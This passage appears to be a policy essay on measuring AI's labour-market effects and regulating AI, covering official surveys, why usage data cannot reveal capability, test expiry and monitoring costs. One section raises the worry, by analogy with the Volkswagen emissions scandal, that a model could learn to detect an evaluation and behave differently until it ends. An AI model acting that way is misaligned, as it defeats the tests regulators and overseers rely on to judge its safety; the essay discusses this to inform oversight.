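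This fits the idea that experienced workers rely on knowledge that tests leave out. But they may also have harder jobs, or be reluctant to believe that a machine could do their work. Workers' own assessments can also be wrong, as when METR's software developers misjudged whether AI was saving them time. The sample is also far from typical. About 30% of respondents work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% are women.

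### Official surveys of businesses and workers

National statistical offices can survey firms and workers who have never used a particular company's product. In the United States, the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and other official surveys track jobs and pay. The Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, wants the government to build on these surveys to learn, among other things, how many firms and workers use AI, how firms that use it differ from those that don't, which skills are losing value, and who is losing a job or dropping out of the labour force.

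EIG argues that the government already has much of what it needs. Agencies could add questions to existing surveys and combine the answers with administrative records, which they already collect for other purposes, such as payroll taxes. They could then see whether firms that adopted AI went on to hire fewer people than similar firms that didn't. This comparison would need care, because early adopters may have been growing faster anyway.

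The wording of a survey question can greatly change the result. If 10% of firms use AI and those firms employ half of all workers, the result could be 10% when firms are counted or 50% when their workers are. Neither figure measures how many people use AI themselves. A manager may also answer "no" without knowing that half the office uses a chatbot on personal accounts.

Surveys of job losses can miss jobs that firms never create. A commenter on EIG's post makes this point about India, where he says technology companies responded to AI by cutting entry-level hiring instead of dismissing staff. He promotes a career service and his figures need checking, but the point is sound. Wilmers and colleagues found a similar pattern at Anthropic, where junior roles made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Statistics on job advertisements would show such a change sooner than layoff counts.

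### Why usage can't reveal ability

Even perfect data on use would leave AI's ability uncertain. A simple formula shows why:

*AI's share of the work = share of tasks it can do × share of firms using it × share of feasible tasks those firms delegate*

The table compares two economies in which AI does the same share of the work. Every firm has the same amount and mix of work, and a feasible task is one that AI can do.

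| | Capable AI, few users | Limited AI, many users |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do | 90% | 10% |
| Firms using AI | 10% | 90% |
| Feasible tasks those firms delegate | 55% | 55% |
| **AI's share of the work** | **5%** | **5%** |
| AI's share if 90% of firms used it | 45% | 5% |

A government that knew only the 5% figure couldn't tell which of the two economies it had. In the first, AI could take over nearly half of the work once more firms bought it, even if the technology didn't improve. In the second, nearly every firm already uses AI, so a large change would require a better model. A government in the first economy should prepare its workers now, while one in the second has more reason to watch for new releases.

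An official survey would help by measuring the share of firms that use AI. If that share is 10%, the other two factors, the share of tasks AI can do and the share of those tasks that firms delegate to it, must multiply to about 50%. Firms can't delegate more than 100% of the tasks AI can do, so AI must be able to do at least half of all tasks. If 90% of firms use AI, the same reasoning gives a minimum of only about 5.5%. Data on use can therefore set a lower limit on ability, but not an upper one.

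Even the lower limit assumes that AI does the delegated work properly. People may hand over tasks it does badly, so someone has to check a sample of the results. To learn more about the upper limit, researchers could ask firms to let AI attempt, under supervision, a random sample of the tasks they normally keep for people, and see how many it completes.

This problem appears in Anthropic's data, which compare three estimates of how much of an occupation's work AI can do. *Observed exposure* is the share of tasks that people already do with Claude, *reported exposure* is the share that workers believe AI could do alone, and *theoretical exposure* is the share that a language model could do in principle. Reported exposure is consistently higher than observed exposure, and theoretical exposure is higher still.

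The gap between observed and reported exposure may be AI capability that nobody has used yet. It may also arise because Anthropic's survey over-represents heavy users and because not everyone in an occupation does all of its tasks. Anthropic treats theoretical exposure as an upper limit, which is safe only if researchers keep revising the estimate as models improve.

### Several measures, regular checks and expiry dates

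Data from real use can become unreliable in the same way that tests do. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) apply Goodhart's law to the whole system of AI oversight. They compare the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, when US regulators learned that the company's engineers had written software to detect an official test and change how the car ran until the test was over. They worry that AI developers could do the same, or that a model could learn to do it without instructions.

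Running a test doesn't normally change a model. The change comes later, when the developer acts on the results, so it is an exaggeration to say that models adapt while someone is evaluating them. This is encouraging for regulators, who can keep some results private and ask developers how they used the others.

One of Gasser and colleagues' three main proposals is to use several measures in place of a single score. For a hiring system, these could include how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects people from different groups at similar rates, and whether it still works on applicants from new backgrounds. A single score would hide cases where improving one measure made another worse.

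They also want independent reviewers to check regularly whether each measure still tracks what it is meant to measure. Warning signs include sudden saturation, contamination, and benchmark gains with no matching improvement in real use. The last sign is the most useful for assessing the measurement gap but the hardest to check, because it requires good data from real use. The reviewers should come from organisations with different incentives, so that no single interest controls the result.

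The final proposal is for tests to expire unless someone shows that they still work. Usually, an outdated test stays in force until someone makes the effort to remove it. An expiry date would shift that effort to the people who want to keep the test.

### Certainty for companies

Using several measures makes it more likely that at least one will raise a false alarm. If a regulator uses six independent measures, and each wrongly flags a sound system 5% of the time, about 26% of sound systems will be flagged at least once. The regulator also needs a rule for what to do when the measures disagree. It should publish the rule in advance. Otherwise, companies won't know what they have to achieve, and officials could pick whichever measure supports the decision they want.

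A fixed expiry date may come too late to keep tests useful and still leave too little time to write new ones. At the rate in METR's November update, the length of software task that models can complete would grow about a hundredfold in two years, so a test that expires after two years could be useless for most of that time. Yet the EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. If tests expire before their replacements are ready, companies will have no valid way to show that they comply.

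A regulator could reduce both problems by linking a test's expiry to evidence, for example by starting work on a new test as soon as two leading models score above 80% on the current one. The old test would remain a minimum requirement until the new one was ready. Running both tests on the same models for a while would also show whether a later change in scores came from the models or from the new test.

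Companies whose products take a long time to develop need more certainty than this. A firm that spends three years developing a medical device can't design it for a test that changes every six months. The regulator could let the firm use the test in force when it applied, and require a newer one after the device goes on sale. Gasser and colleagues point to a related method at the US Food and Drug Administration, where a company sets out in advance how it will modify an AI device and check each change.

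### Cost, privacy and learning after harm

Monitoring judgement-heavy work takes a lot of staff time because people have to read it. If checking one of the ministry's letters takes ten minutes, checking all 50,000 would take more than 8,300 hours a month, the work of about 50 people. Checking a random sample of 500 would take about 83 hours. If 2% of the sampled letters contained an error, the margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points either way, which is good enough for most decisions. But a sample of that size would miss a mistake that occurs in one letter in 10,000 about 95% of the time, so the ministry would still need an easy way for the public to complain.

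Privacy limits what anyone can learn about the context of a reply. To judge whether a reply was right, a reviewer may need the whole case file, including the citizen's health and income. Removing those details protects the citizen but also removes evidence the reviewer may need. Even anonymous records can identify someone if they include exact times and activities, as Rao and colleagues note. Totals such as those in the Economic Index are safer to publish, but they can't show whether a particular decision made sense. The ministry's staff are already allowed to read the files, so they could judge the sample and publish only the error rate.

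A more basic objection is that monitoring detects many harms only after they have happened. Suppose a system has a million uses a day, and a fault harms someone in one of every 100,000 uses. If the company takes the full 15 days to report the fault and keeps the system running, the fault will harm about 150 more people. If the company had limited the system to 10,000 uses a day at first, the fault would harm one or two people over the same period. However, the company would also learn about the fault more slowly, since it would wait ten days on average for the first case.

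Gradual release works for faults that a company can correct. It offers little protection against harms so severe that even one case is unacceptable, such as help with a biological weapon. It also doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A participant in the NIST workshops called these models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". For both severe harms and open-weight models, a government has to rely mainly on evidence from before release, including tests that may have missed the ability in question.
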